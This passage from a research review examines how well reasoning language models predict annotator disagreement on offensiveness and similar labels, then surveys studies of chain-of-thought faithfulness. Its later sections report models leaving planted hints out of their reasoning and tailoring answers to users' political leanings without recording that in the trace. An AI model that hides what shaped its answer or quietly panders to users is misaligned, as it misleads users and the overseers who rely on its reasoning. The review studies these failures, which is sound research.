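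Part of the explanation is that Ni and colleagues asked different questions in the two prompts. When they planned to count answers, they asked the model for the label that most annotators would choose. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 60% of annotators would call a post hateful. It should then answer "hateful" all ten times, since that is the most likely label. The count gives a predicted share of 100%, which is off by 40 percentage points despite the model's correct estimate. Asking for the label of one randomly chosen annotator would have been fairer.

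The same difference explains why counting answers was better for finding the majority label than having the model state a percentage, which won only 28% of the comparisons. When the researchers counted answers, reasoning models also beat ordinary ones at finding the majority label in 62.5% of comparisons. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that a long trace determines a model's top choice but doesn't produce accurate shares for the other options.

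Models are often better at describing a distribution than at drawing from it, even when the question is the same. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed this with a biased coin in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. When they told a model the chance of heads and asked it to simulate a flip, the probability it gave to the token for heads was often far from the number in the prompt. The results were much closer when they asked for the distribution in words or for a sequence of 30 flips.

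They found the same gap with survey questions and people's interest in books. GPT-4's stated distributions were off by 0.229 on average, its 30-answer sequences by 0.278 and its token probabilities by 0.550. Giving every answer an equal chance would have been off by 0.363, less than the token probabilities were. The sequences were at a disadvantage, because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) adopted stated distributions because of these results.

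These were chat models from 2024, and training on human preferences tends to concentrate a model's probabilities on a few answers. Token probabilities can work well in a model trained differently, as the winner of a later competition showed.

### Small models trained on human votes

Ni and colleagues also fine-tuned two small classifiers, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, to predict the share of annotators who chose a label. They used 2,000 items each for hate speech and the emotion tasks, and 1,250 for the chatbot comparisons. The training minimised the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual shares.

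On ordinary Gab posts, DeBERTa was off by 0.115, compared with 0.135 for the best language model, a distilled reasoning model with 14 billion parameters and five examples in its prompt. DeBERTa also better predicted which posts would be divisive, with a variance correlation of 0.554, compared with 0.461 for the best language model. The classifiers also came closest to the human shares on all three emotion tasks.

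The classifiers had seen thousands of votes from the same pool of annotators, while the language models had seen at most five examples, so the comparison isn't like for like. It does show what a platform could gain by collecting such votes.

The classifiers did worse on divisive Gab posts, where DeBERTa was off by 0.256, compared with about 0.18 for the best language model. DeBERTa had probably learned to predict low shares of hate votes because few posts in the training data drew many.

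On the divisive chatbot comparisons, by contrast, ModernBERT was off by only 0.094, far less than any language model. But on the ordinary comparisons its variance correlation was 0.003, so it had learned almost nothing about which ones divide people. It probably scored well by predicting shares near the middle for every comparison.

A reasoning model could learn from the same votes if its reward rose as its stated share got closer to the annotators' share. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) surveys earlier work on training with ambiguous labels and reports that researchers had not yet extended it to reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO.

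### Reading the guidelines as a rulebook

To find out why R1 and V3 differed, Ni and colleagues read both models' reasoning on 40 Gab posts for which the predictions were furthest apart. Annotators were divided on half of these posts and nearly unanimous on the other half. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them in the same way. V3 had the same instructions, but its reasoning dealt more with how people from different backgrounds might react.

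The writer of one post gloated about watching "the left" panic over a Supreme Court retirement. R1 tended not to classify "the left" as a protected group, so it predicted that the annotators would agree that such posts weren't hateful. According to V3's output, people who identify with the left might take offence. V3 predicted more disagreement than R1 in 35 of the 40 cases.

That fits the results on ordinary and divisive items quite well. If R1 predicts that everyone will reach the same verdict, it will be right about most posts and badly wrong about contested ones. That also resembles the shift in focus from readers to definitions that Amin and colleagues called criterion drift.

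The 85% applies only to posts on which the two models differed most, so R1 may well treat the guidelines this way less often in general. The wording of the guidelines may also have contributed to this. They counted a post as hate speech if it contained profanity "that may or may not be directed at individuals or groups". A model that applies that rule literally will label a post containing a swear word as hate speech even when it expects most readers not to object.

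V3 didn't reliably predict people's reactions either. Capital letters and exclamation marks affected its predictions more than those of the reasoning models. In one example, no annotators called "DEFEND EUROPA" hateful, but an ordinary model with chain-of-thought prompting predicted that 60% would, and a reasoning model predicted 30%. The reasoning models had a different bias. They gave high hatefulness scores to posts that expressed conservative views, such as opposition to abortion, when annotators generally agreed that the posts weren't hateful.

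### Ten guesses from Qwen3

A second test of reasoning models comes from LeWiDi-2025, the competition on predicting annotators' votes. None of its four datasets covers offensiveness. The closest are 18,778 short online exchanges in nine languages, which annotators marked as ironic or not, and a set of English replies, which annotators rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6. The other two datasets, on paraphrases and on whether one sentence follows from another, have only 500 items each.

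Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, entered the reasoning model Qwen3-32B without training it on any of the data. They had it predict each item ten times, then averaged the predictions for the shares and took a majority vote for individual annotators. They also tried best-of-N selection, in which a second model graded each step of the reasoning as great, okay or bad, and they used the prediction with the best average grade.

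The table gives the distance from the human shares. Each dataset has its own scale, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shares in the training data | 0.26 | 1.14 | 2.89 | 0.27 |
| One prediction | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 0.22 |
| Average of ten | 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.78 | 0.20 |
| Best-graded steps | 0.26 | 1.01 | 1.93 | 0.22 |
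| Closest of the ten, chosen with the answers known | 0.11 | 0.51 | 1.29 | 0.11 |

Averaging improved the predictions on all four datasets, but it could hardly have done otherwise. The distance from an average can't exceed the average of the distances:

|p − (p̂₁ + … + p̂₁₀) / 10| ≤ (|p − p̂₁| + … + |p − p̂₁₀|) / 10

If 60% of annotators find a reply ironic and two runs predict 50% and 90%, the runs are off by 10 and 30 percentage points, or 20 on average, while their mean of 70% is off by only 10. Averaging helps only when some runs guess too high and others too low. As this implies, Ruiz and colleagues found that averaging helped most on items where the ten predictions varied most.

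Choosing the prediction with the best-graded steps made almost no difference on the annotation tasks, although the same method raised the share of correct answers by 14% and 18% on two sets of mathematics problems. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's steps on the annotation tasks were too vague to grade. One solution began by proposing to "identify elements of sarcasm", which would apply to any item in the dataset. They also report that Qwen3 wrote about a tenth as much on these tasks as on the harder mathematics problems.

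The grader saw only a list of steps that Qwen3 wrote afterwards, not the original trace. The original traces for the example were specific enough, but better steps might not have solved the problem. In one trace, Qwen3 reasoned sensibly that a blunt reply to a friend wasn't sarcastic and that most annotators would give it the lowest rating. It then considered putting 70%, 80% or 90% on that rating and chose 70% "to be safe". The reasoning supports all three figures equally well, so grading it couldn't show which was closest to the actual share of annotators who chose that rating.

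The large improvement in the last row of the table comes from using the known answers to pick the closest of ten predictions, which would improve even random guesses. This improvement doesn't show that any grader could find the best prediction without the answers.

Small changes to the prompt had mixed effects. Telling Qwen3 to think about different annotators' perspectives improved its predictions slightly on three datasets and made no difference on the fourth. Adding a dictionary definition improved predictions for sarcasm but worsened them for irony.

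Qwen3 did much worse at predicting how individual annotators would label irony. A single prediction was wrong 43% of the time, and a vote over ten predictions was wrong 40% of the time. A baseline that always gave the annotator's most common label was wrong 30% of the time. Qwen3's single predictions were no better than random guesses that used each label about as often as the annotators did, which would be wrong about 42% of the time.

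Qwen3 received the annotators' age, gender and similar details but not their other labels. The baseline used the annotator's labelling habits and no information about the post, and those habits were more useful for prediction. Ruiz and colleagues didn't run Qwen3 with its reasoning switched off, so the experiment can't show whether the reasoning helped or hurt.

### Systems that knew the annotators

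The best entries took the annotators' habits into account. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the overall winner of both tasks, which used a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and no reasoning trace. For each prediction, the prompt contained as many of the annotator's past labels as would fit, about 16 for irony and 29 for sarcasm. The system took the probability of each label directly from the model. To predict the share of each label for an item, it averaged these probabilities over the item's annotators.

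*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the runner-up, which also prompted a language model with each annotator's past labels and added up the predicted votes. Other teams trained much smaller classifiers. The table gives the irony test set results from Leonardelli and colleagues, who organised the competition. The distances are half the official scores, which count the error on both labels.

| System | Distance from the shares | Wrong about individuals |
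|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL: Gemma 3, fine-tuned, with past labels | 0.211 | 28.9% |
| PromotionGo: several small classifiers averaged | 0.214 | not entered |
| McMaster: small classifier with demographics | 0.220 | 31.1% |
| twinhter: small classifier with annotator details | 0.224 | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning, ten runs combined | 0.233 | 41.4% |
| DeMeVa: language model with past labels | 0.235 | 30.0% |
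| Most common label or average shares | 0.259 | 31.6% |

Qwen3 predicted the shares about as well as the runner-up, without training on the data or seeing past labels. But it was far behind every other system in the table at predicting individuals. The two results are compatible because errors about individuals can cancel out in a total.

No system predicted individual annotators' labels well on this dataset. Only Opt-ICL did significantly better than the baseline, and it still got 28.9% of the labels wrong. The organisers suggest that the large number of annotators, 506, made the task harder.

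Sorensen and Choi removed parts of their system to see what each contributed. Keeping only one past label in the prompt raised the error on individuals from 28.9% to 30.5%, while leaving out the annotators' demographics raised it to only 29.5%. Without any extra training, the error rose to 33.6%, worse than the baseline, and the distance from the shares rose from 0.211 to 0.254. Untrained Gemma was therefore worse at predicting the shares than untrained Qwen3, despite having the past labels. Reasoning may or may not be the cause, since the models also differ in size and much else, but the gap is a reason not to treat the competition results as evidence against reasoning.

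Qwen3 also ranked higher on the inference dataset, where it tied for third on the shares. One of the two joint winners, a team called Uncertain (Mis)Takes, used written reasoning differently, as evidence of how many readings a text allows. It had a language model write 128 explanations for each item, grouped the compatible ones, and trained a model on human votes to predict the shares from how varied the groups were. The rankings on this dataset are uncertain, though, because it has only 50 test items.

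### Comparing different models

Disagreement between models is another clue to which texts will divide people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 13 models label the same texts and compared their labels with those of human annotators. In the more reliable studies it drew on, the models' average agreement with a held-out human fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. On the texts that divided people, the models also disagreed more with each other, and most were more sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

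A platform could therefore run several models and send moderators the posts that the models label differently, without prompting any of them to predict annotators' responses. The share of models that choose a label may still differ from the share of people who would choose it. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), recent studies found only a partial match between the spread of models' labels and the spread of people's, and the match varied by model. If all the models miss an insult that only some readers recognise, they will agree with each other and the post won't reach a moderator.

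## Why does reasoning settle the label but not the uncertainty?

Reasoning models can find the majority label and still predict poorly how people will split, especially on divisive posts. This may be because a trace strongly affects which label a model chooses but has much less effect on how the model divides the remaining probability.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which models answered after reading each other's reasoning traces. The trace almost completely determined which label a model chose, but how far the model's label shares were from the human shares depended mostly on which model was reading. The second finding is weaker because it rests partly on an unusual way of calculating shares. Training experiments also suggest that models can reason while keeping more of their uncertainty.

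### Giving one model another model's reasoning

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per item. The dataset has three parts, each with about 1,500 items selected to be ambiguous. In MNLI and SNLI, people decided whether a short text made a statement true, false or undetermined. In αNLI, they chose which of two events better explained how a story got from its beginning to its end.

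The experiment went as follows:

1. Seven open reasoning models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, each wrote a trace for every item.
2. Each model read its own traces and those of the other six, which made 49 pairings of a reader with a source of traces.
3. For each item, the researchers took the scores that the reader gave to the possible answers (A, B or C) and converted them into shares.
4. For each pairing, they calculated the accuracy against the majority label and the average distance from the human shares. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they move apart.

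If the trace decides the result, seven models that read the same trace should score alike. If the model decides it, each model should score about the same whichever trace it reads. Analysis of variance measures how much of the variation in the scores goes with each. Here is an invented example with two models and two sources of traces, showing distances from the human shares:

| | Trace 1 | Trace 2 |
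|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Model B | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Switching traces changes the distance by 0.02, and switching models changes it by 0.06. The analysis compares the squares of these differences, whose ratio is 1 to 9, so the trace explains 10% of the variation and the model explains 90%. In real data, the two shares usually add up to less than 100%, because a trace can affect some models more than others.

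On MNLI, the trace explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy but only 8.7% of the variation in distance from the human shares. The model's identity explained 83.3% of the variation in distance on MNLI, 67.7% on SNLI and 76.9% on αNLI.

Despite these percentages, the traces carried some information about how people divide. The distance fell after reasoning in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, and both exceptions came from Seed-OSS. On MNLI, the average distance fell from 0.085 to 0.078 even though five of the seven models became less accurate. Traces from other models also reduced the distance in nearly all pairings.

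There also wasn't much variation to explain. When the models read their own traces on MNLI, their distances ranged only from 0.072 to 0.083.

### When the trace takes over

Chen and colleagues then cut each trace into ten roughly equal parts, mostly at the ends of sentences. After each part, they stopped the reasoning and had the model answer. The first three columns of figures show how much of the variation in accuracy the trace explained, and the last shows how much of the variation in distance it explained on MNLI.

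| Amount of trace read | MNLI accuracy | SNLI accuracy | αNLI accuracy | MNLI distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 4.2% |
| 80% | 38.3% | 33.2% | 76.2% | 7.0% |
| 90% | 65.2% | 43.9% | 83.5% | 8.5% |
| All | 99.5% | 98.6% | 99.4% | 8.7% |

The trace's influence on accuracy jumps near the end on MNLI and SNLI but builds more gradually on αNLI. The jump could come from only a few label changes in the last tenth, because the trace's percentage also rises when differences between the models disappear, and settling the few that remain can push it close to 100%.

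The experiment also doesn't show that the models followed each other's arguments. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), another study of swapped traces, points out that a model given a trace may extract the answer from it, build on the trace's partial reasoning, or solve the problem on its own.

### Shares that aren't the model's probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score. It normally turns these scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which greatly magnifies the differences between them. Chen and colleagues instead divided each raw score by the sum of the scores for the possible answers. Suppose a model gives A a score of 24 and gives B and C 18 each:

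| Conversion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the sum | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Softmax at a temperature of 10 | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| Softmax at a temperature of 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The last row gives the probabilities the model would use to choose among the three answers at the ordinary setting. In this example the model is nearly certain of A, but the first method makes it look undecided. Adding 10 to all three scores wouldn't change these probabilities, but it would shift the first method's shares to 38%, 31% and 31%. Two models could therefore get different distances just because one tends to give higher raw scores, and the analysis would attribute that difference to the model's identity.

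The researchers chose this method because they thought softmax could distort the relative preferences they wanted to compare. When they repeated the MNLI analysis with softmax at a temperature of 10, the model still explained 77.1% of the variation in distance, compared with 13.3% for the trace. Softmax removes the effect of generally higher scores, but a temperature of 10 still flattens the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, all seven models might put nearly all their probability on the label that the trace favours, and the distance would then depend mainly on the trace.

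The analysis of rankings avoids this problem because none of these conversions changes the order of the labels. Which model was used explained 71.1% of the variation in how well the models ranked the three labels on MNLI, and 81.7% on SNLI. This is better evidence that models rely on their own tendencies when they rank the labels they didn't choose.

But that evidence doesn't carry over to a choice between "offensive" and "not offensive". With two labels, choosing the first also fixes the second, leaving no other options to rank. In αNLI, which has only two options, the trace explained 99.4% of the variation in both ranking and accuracy. The only uncertainty left is how much probability the second label gets, which is what the conversion distorts. None of the three tasks involved offensiveness. I therefore expect the finding about the chosen label to carry over to offensive posts more readily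 than the finding about uncertainty.

### Narrower scores from automated judges

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used softmax probabilities and found that reasoning narrowed their spread. GPT-4o and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored chatbot responses from 1 to 9, either directly or after writing a brief explanation. The researchers compared taking the most likely score with averaging all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives 60% to a score of 7 and 40% to an 8, the average is 7.4, which keeps some of the uncertainty that is lost by reporting only the 7.

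When GPT-4o wrote an explanation first, the standard deviation of its scores on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known human preferences, fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.8 to 0.5.

Direct scoring identified the response people preferred more accurately than scoring with an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons that used the average score. Removing the explanation raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 72.7% to 79.3% with the average score, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% with the most likely score. The larger gain with the average suggests that the spread of scores contained useful information.

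Reasoning did help when the models chose the better of two responses without scoring them. On MT-Bench, another set of human preferences, the small model Prometheus 2 was right 75.4% of the time with an explanation and 33.4% without one. Explanations narrowed the spread here too, at least for GPT-4o and Llama, so better reasoning can sometimes outweigh the loss of spread.

A wide spread can also misrepresent human disagreement. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o's spread correlated with people's disagreement at 0.24 with direct scoring and 0.21 with explanations. For Llama, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.21. Explanations made both models look much more certain, but they didn't consistently make the spread a worse predictor of which comparisons would divide people.

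### Why a trace might remove uncertainty

Chen and colleagues suggest that the ending of the trace is responsible. Their examples end with lines such as "Thus choose A", which strongly signal the top answer but not how plausible the other answers are. If they're right, deleting the conclusion should weaken the trace's influence on the label and leave the model less certain, but they didn't test this.

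*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) describes a related test in which removing explicit answer statements from traces barely reduced accuracy. The useful information was spread through the text, which is evidence against models simply copying the final line. But the test measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the final line removes uncertainty.

A second possibility is that the whole trace commits the model to one reading, with or without a closing statement. Welch and colleagues had a model reason and answer several times in one conversation, and its confidence rose to almost 100% after the first round. They argue that a trace can have this effect without stating the answer word for word, as long as its reasoning clearly points to one.

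That fits the earlier example, in which the model read a post as hostile in some runs and as friendly in others. Little uncertainty remained after each trace, but the label still varied between runs. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes the same loss of uncertainty in models that answer questions about images.

If this explanation is right, the model should look certain after each trace, but repeated traces should lead to different labels. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the spread after a single trace, so their results fit the first prediction but don't test whether labels differ between traces.

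The third explanation is that training rewards a single answer and gives no credit for describing the alternatives. It predicts that a different reward would preserve uncertainty even though the model still reasons. *SHALA-LLM* tests this by training Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to state a percentage for each label. These are the results on ChaosNLI:

| Training | Accuracy | Distance from human shares |
|---|---|---|
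| None | 60.3% | 0.375 |
| Reward for the majority label | 69.9% | 0.477 |
| Reward for matching the human shares | 76.8% | 0.181 |

Rewarding the majority label made the model more accurate but moved its percentages further from the human shares, as the training explanation predicts. Rewarding the shares improved both. (The distances aren't comparable with those in the trace-swapping experiment, because this model stated its percentages.)

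The second reward also gave extra weight to items people disagreed on, but this weighting probably contributed little. GRPO, the training method, rescales the rewards for each item's answers, so multiplying them all by the same number changes almost nothing. Without the extra weight, the distance was 0.192, still far below the distance with the majority reward.

But training on one answer doesn't always make the shares worse. On GoEmotions, rewarding the majority label reduced the distance from 0.681 to 0.542, and the full reward based on human shares reduced it to 0.465.

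Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test for offensiveness in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*. They trained Qwen3-8B on MD-Agreement in several ways. Each version gave a label and a confidence score, and the researchers used these to calculate the predicted share of annotators choosing each label.

| Training examples | Reward afterwards | Accuracy | Average error in the shares |
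|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | None | 81.7% | 0.196 |
| Majority labels | Majority label | 83.1% | 0.202 |
| Labels, explanations and confidence | None | 80.4% | 0.173 |
| Labels, explanations and confidence | Majority label | 81.9% | 0.168 |
| The same, weighted by agreement | Human shares and good explanations | 83.6% | 0.160 |

The best version was about as accurate as the one trained only on majority labels, and its predicted vote shares were closer to the annotators' votes. Most of the improvement in the shares came from the training examples. Adding explanations and confidence to those examples reduced the error from 0.202 to 0.168, even though the reward still depended only on the majority label. Training with this reward did not remove the uncertainty the model had already learned to express.

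These results support a weaker version of the training explanation, in which models express human disagreement poorly because nobody has trained them to express it. They provide less evidence about the effect of reasoning before a label, because the prompt put the label before the explanation. The explanation could still affect the confidence score, which came last.

The three explanations are compatible, since training on single answers could teach a model both to commit early and to end with a firm conclusion. The training experiments give the strongest evidence so far, because they changed the examples or the reward and measured the effect on the shares. An experiment on offensive posts could separate the other two explanations by deleting the conclusions from many traces per post and checking whether each trace still led to a confident label.

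### Recovering other readings from a trace

A model can discuss several answers in its trace before it settles on one. In an example from *Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 considered how someone would feel after retaking a failed test and passing. It gave reasons for "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud", noted that the first two were possible, and then chose "accomplished". Someone who sees only the final answer would miss the reasons for the other two.

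The researchers tried to recover those reasons by having a language model extract the statements for and against each answer. They matched each statement to a clause in the original trace to reduce paraphrasing and invention, then gave the statements to a smaller model and asked it to judge the answers.

On 500 language-inference items, statements from R1's traces that supported an answer raised the agreement between a small Qwen model's ranking of the answers and people's ranking from 0.50 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. Explanations written by people raised it to 0.74. The statements from the traces barely reduced the distance between the model's probabilities and the share of people choosing each answer, from 0.264 to 0.255. So the traces contained information about the alternatives, but it improved the model's ranking more than its estimate of the exact shares. This makes the method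 less promising for offensiveness, where ranking two labels only identifies the majority.

Statements against an answer were less useful than statements for one, and using them alone made the predictions worse. The arguments against answers in the traces were often vague, while the reasons for an answer were more explicit.

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) proposes stopping a reasoning trace at several points, sampling many continuations from each point and counting the final answers. If half the continuations from the middle of a trace end in "offensive" and half in "not offensive", the trace up to that point hasn't settled the label. This method could show at what point the model drops one reading of the text, but it requires many extra runs and still measures the model's uncertainty rather than people's.

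Models can also learn to give several possible answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three possible medical diagnoses after a single trace. It averaged 0.79 correct diagnoses per case, compared with 0.62 from sampling three times from a model trained to give one diagnosis, and used 43% fewer tokens. But its first diagnosis was right in only 42% of cases, down from 50%. For offensiveness, listing both "offensive" and "not offensive" would be useful to a platform only if the model gave its confidence in each.

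A trace can describe several readings and still end with the wrong probabilities. In an example from *SHALA-LLM*, people read that economists tired of clever analyses and turned to collecting data. They then judged the statement that the economists tired of both. Forty-five percent thought it followed from the text, 38% thought it contradicted the text, and 17% chose neither. Before training, the model wrote that only one reading was valid and put 100% on contradiction. After training, it described different readings and called the probability of contradiction "high" and that of neither "moderate". It then gave 30% to contradiction and 50% to neither, the answer that the fewest people had chosen.

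## Does the reasoning text explain the judgement?

A platform that removes a post may have to tell the author why, but a reasoning trace isn't always a reliable explanation. Traces usually read well, but their arguments don't always support the label. Tests with planted hints also show that models can leave out something that influenced their answer. How often this happens varies greatly between models.

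A trace can be useful even if it doesn't explain the label. Its length partly indicates how hard the decision is. Showing traces to human annotators may also make them agree more, though that doesn't mean their labels are better.

### Readable, well argued and faithful

Suppose a model labels "nice one, genius" offensive, and its trace mentions the mocking tone as the reason. The trace is readable because anyone can follow it. It supports the label if a mocking tone is a good enough reason to call the post offensive. But it is faithful only if the tone led the model to that label. If the model would have called the same words harmless under a different username, the trace leaves out part of the reason for the label.

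*Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), which covers hate speech detection, draws a similar distinction for words that a model highlights as its reasons. Raters score plausibility on whether a person would pick similar words, and faithfulness on whether the words reflect what probably influenced the model. They can judge plausibility just by reading, but their faithfulness scores are more of a guess because the highlighted words don't show the model's computation.

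Some traces aren't available to read. In the experiment with political personas, DeepSeek-R1 supplied detailed traces, while o4-mini supplied only a few short summaries. A readable trace is also weak evidence of how a model reached its judgement, since GPT-4o mini wrote plausible traces even when the examples in its prompt were nonsense.

A trace can also be easy to follow without showing which answer it will lead to. An article from Harvard's D3, a research institute, describes models choosing between honesty and deception. Reasoning made them more honest, but their traces often weighed the pros and cons evenly, and the final decision wasn't easy to predict from them.

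### Do the stated reasons hold up?

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, tested whether models stand by the reasons they give. They took 1,024 texts from each of five datasets, most of them toxic, and put each text through up to three stages:

1. The model says whether the text is toxic and lists its reasons.
2. In a fresh conversation, the model sees the text and the reasons, and says whether the decision needs any further reasons.
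3. If the model called the text toxic, it sees one reason at a time and says whether it needs another. If it called the text harmless, it sees the list with one reason missing and answers the same question.

The last stage assumes that a single violation makes a text toxic, so a text is harmless only if it contains none. A consistent model should therefore treat any one reason for "toxic" as sufficient, but detect when a reason for "harmless" is missing.

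The table shows how often three of the four models gave the consistent answer, averaged over the datasets. The second column covers further reasons found in the text.

| Model | Full list needs nothing more | One reason is enough for "toxic" | A missing reason matters for "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95% | 20% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 77% | 22% |
| Ministral 8B | 0% | 0% | 63% |

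The fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B, accepted a single reason for "toxic" only 2% of the time. It and Ministral often repeated their verdict instead of answering the question. Llama 3.1 8B's output was inconsistent in another way. About half the time it classed a full list of reasons as needing nothing more, but it added further reasons at least 80% of the time.

Ministral answered that more reasons were needed almost regardless of the list it was given, so its 63% isn't a sign of good reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B may have the opposite bias, towards accepting lists. It accepted nearly all the full lists, but it also rarely flagged a missing reason for "harmless".

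Its 20% for single reasons is harder to interpret. In the first prompt, Mothilal and colleagues asked for reasons that were "jointly sufficient" and didn't repeat one another, so the reasons may work only in combination. Praising someone's English and mentioning their nationality might each be harmless alone but insulting together. Answering that one of these reasons isn't enough could therefore be sensible, but they count that answer as a failure.

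None of the four models is a reasoning model, and each gave its decision before its reasons. The study therefore shows that models can struggle to defend a label they have already chosen. Running the later stages on reasons taken from a reasoning model's trace would show whether reasoning before deciding makes the argument more consistent.

### Testing faithfulness with a planted hint

To check whether a trace leaves something out, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced the answer. They usually plant it themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its trace mentions the hint:

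Acknowledgement rate = switches where the trace acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives examples of such hints. One is a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, and any reference to a professor, an academic authority or Stanford counts as acknowledging it. In another, the answer is hidden in lines of data that appear to come with the question.

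Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They showed that hints such as an expert's supposed opinion could systematically change the answers of ordinary models with chain-of-thought prompting, without appearing in the models' reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

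Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or 29% of the runs with a hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

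The type of hint mattered too. Models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to someone's opinion, but only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency. Young also describes a logic-puzzle study by Cornish and Rogers, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model's faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints were used.

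The grading method also affects the result. When Young graded the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.06). The gap between 39% and 89.9% is too large for grading alone to explain, but smaller differences between studies may not mean anything.

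By a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they have recognised, but it may simply arise because final answers to multiple-choice questions are usually short and don't explain much. Either way, a platform that keeps only the final explanation will lose information from the trace.

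*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) warns that searching traces for words can mislead, because a trace can mention a hint that played no part in its reasoning. It also argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. Models sometimes change their answers when researchers merely rerun the prompt, so some switches to the hinted answer will happen by chance. In those cases, leaving out the hint doesn't show that the trace is unfaithful, because the hint had no effect.

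Models can also write unfaithful traces when nobody has planted a biasing cue in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models show systematic biases on naturally worded questions and then justify their answers without mentioning the bias. Reasoning models did this less than ordinary models, but still did it.

### Political preferences the trace doesn't mention

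Most of these tests use questions with right answers. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open reasoning models on questions closer to subjective labels, where people's values differ, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt also revealed that the user was, for example, liberal or conservative.

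The user's preference appeared either in their message or in the result of a tool, such as a search of their emails. It was either stated in a summary or left for the model to infer from the emails. The researchers checked whether the answer took the user's side and whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor it.

All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it. The difference between the tool and user-message rates ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B.

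The researchers also calculated how often an answer took the user's side without the trace recording a decision to do so:

Unrecorded share = share of answers that take the user's side × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

If half the answers take the user's side and 60% of their traces record that decision, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) take the user's side with no record of the decision in the trace. In every model, this share was higher for preferences from tools, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

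Some of these answers may not have been tailored to the user. Each question appeared with both preferences, so a model that always took the same side would match the user half the time, and the overall match rates were only 43% to 58%. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position without the preference. But a longer prompt could lead a model to take a position for other reasons.

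More reasoning reduced the unrecorded share in some models. For GPT-OSS-120B, raising its reasoning effort from medium to high lowered the share by 5 to 12 percentage points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change.

The researchers also had GPT-5.6-Luna try to identify tailored answers. Given one tailored and one untailored response, it would rank them correctly about 71% to 73% of the time. Removing the reasoning traces lowered this by at most two percentage points, so most of what it could detect was already visible in the answer and its context.

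In the trace-swapping experiment, the trace almost completely determined the model's label. That doesn't show that the trace is faithful, because a hint in the prompt can influence the trace without being mentioned in it. None of these studies tested for this by placing a hint beside an offensive post. It would be easy to add a note saying that another moderator had removed the post, then check whether the model changed its label and whether the trace mentioned the note.

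### People and models slow down on the same choices

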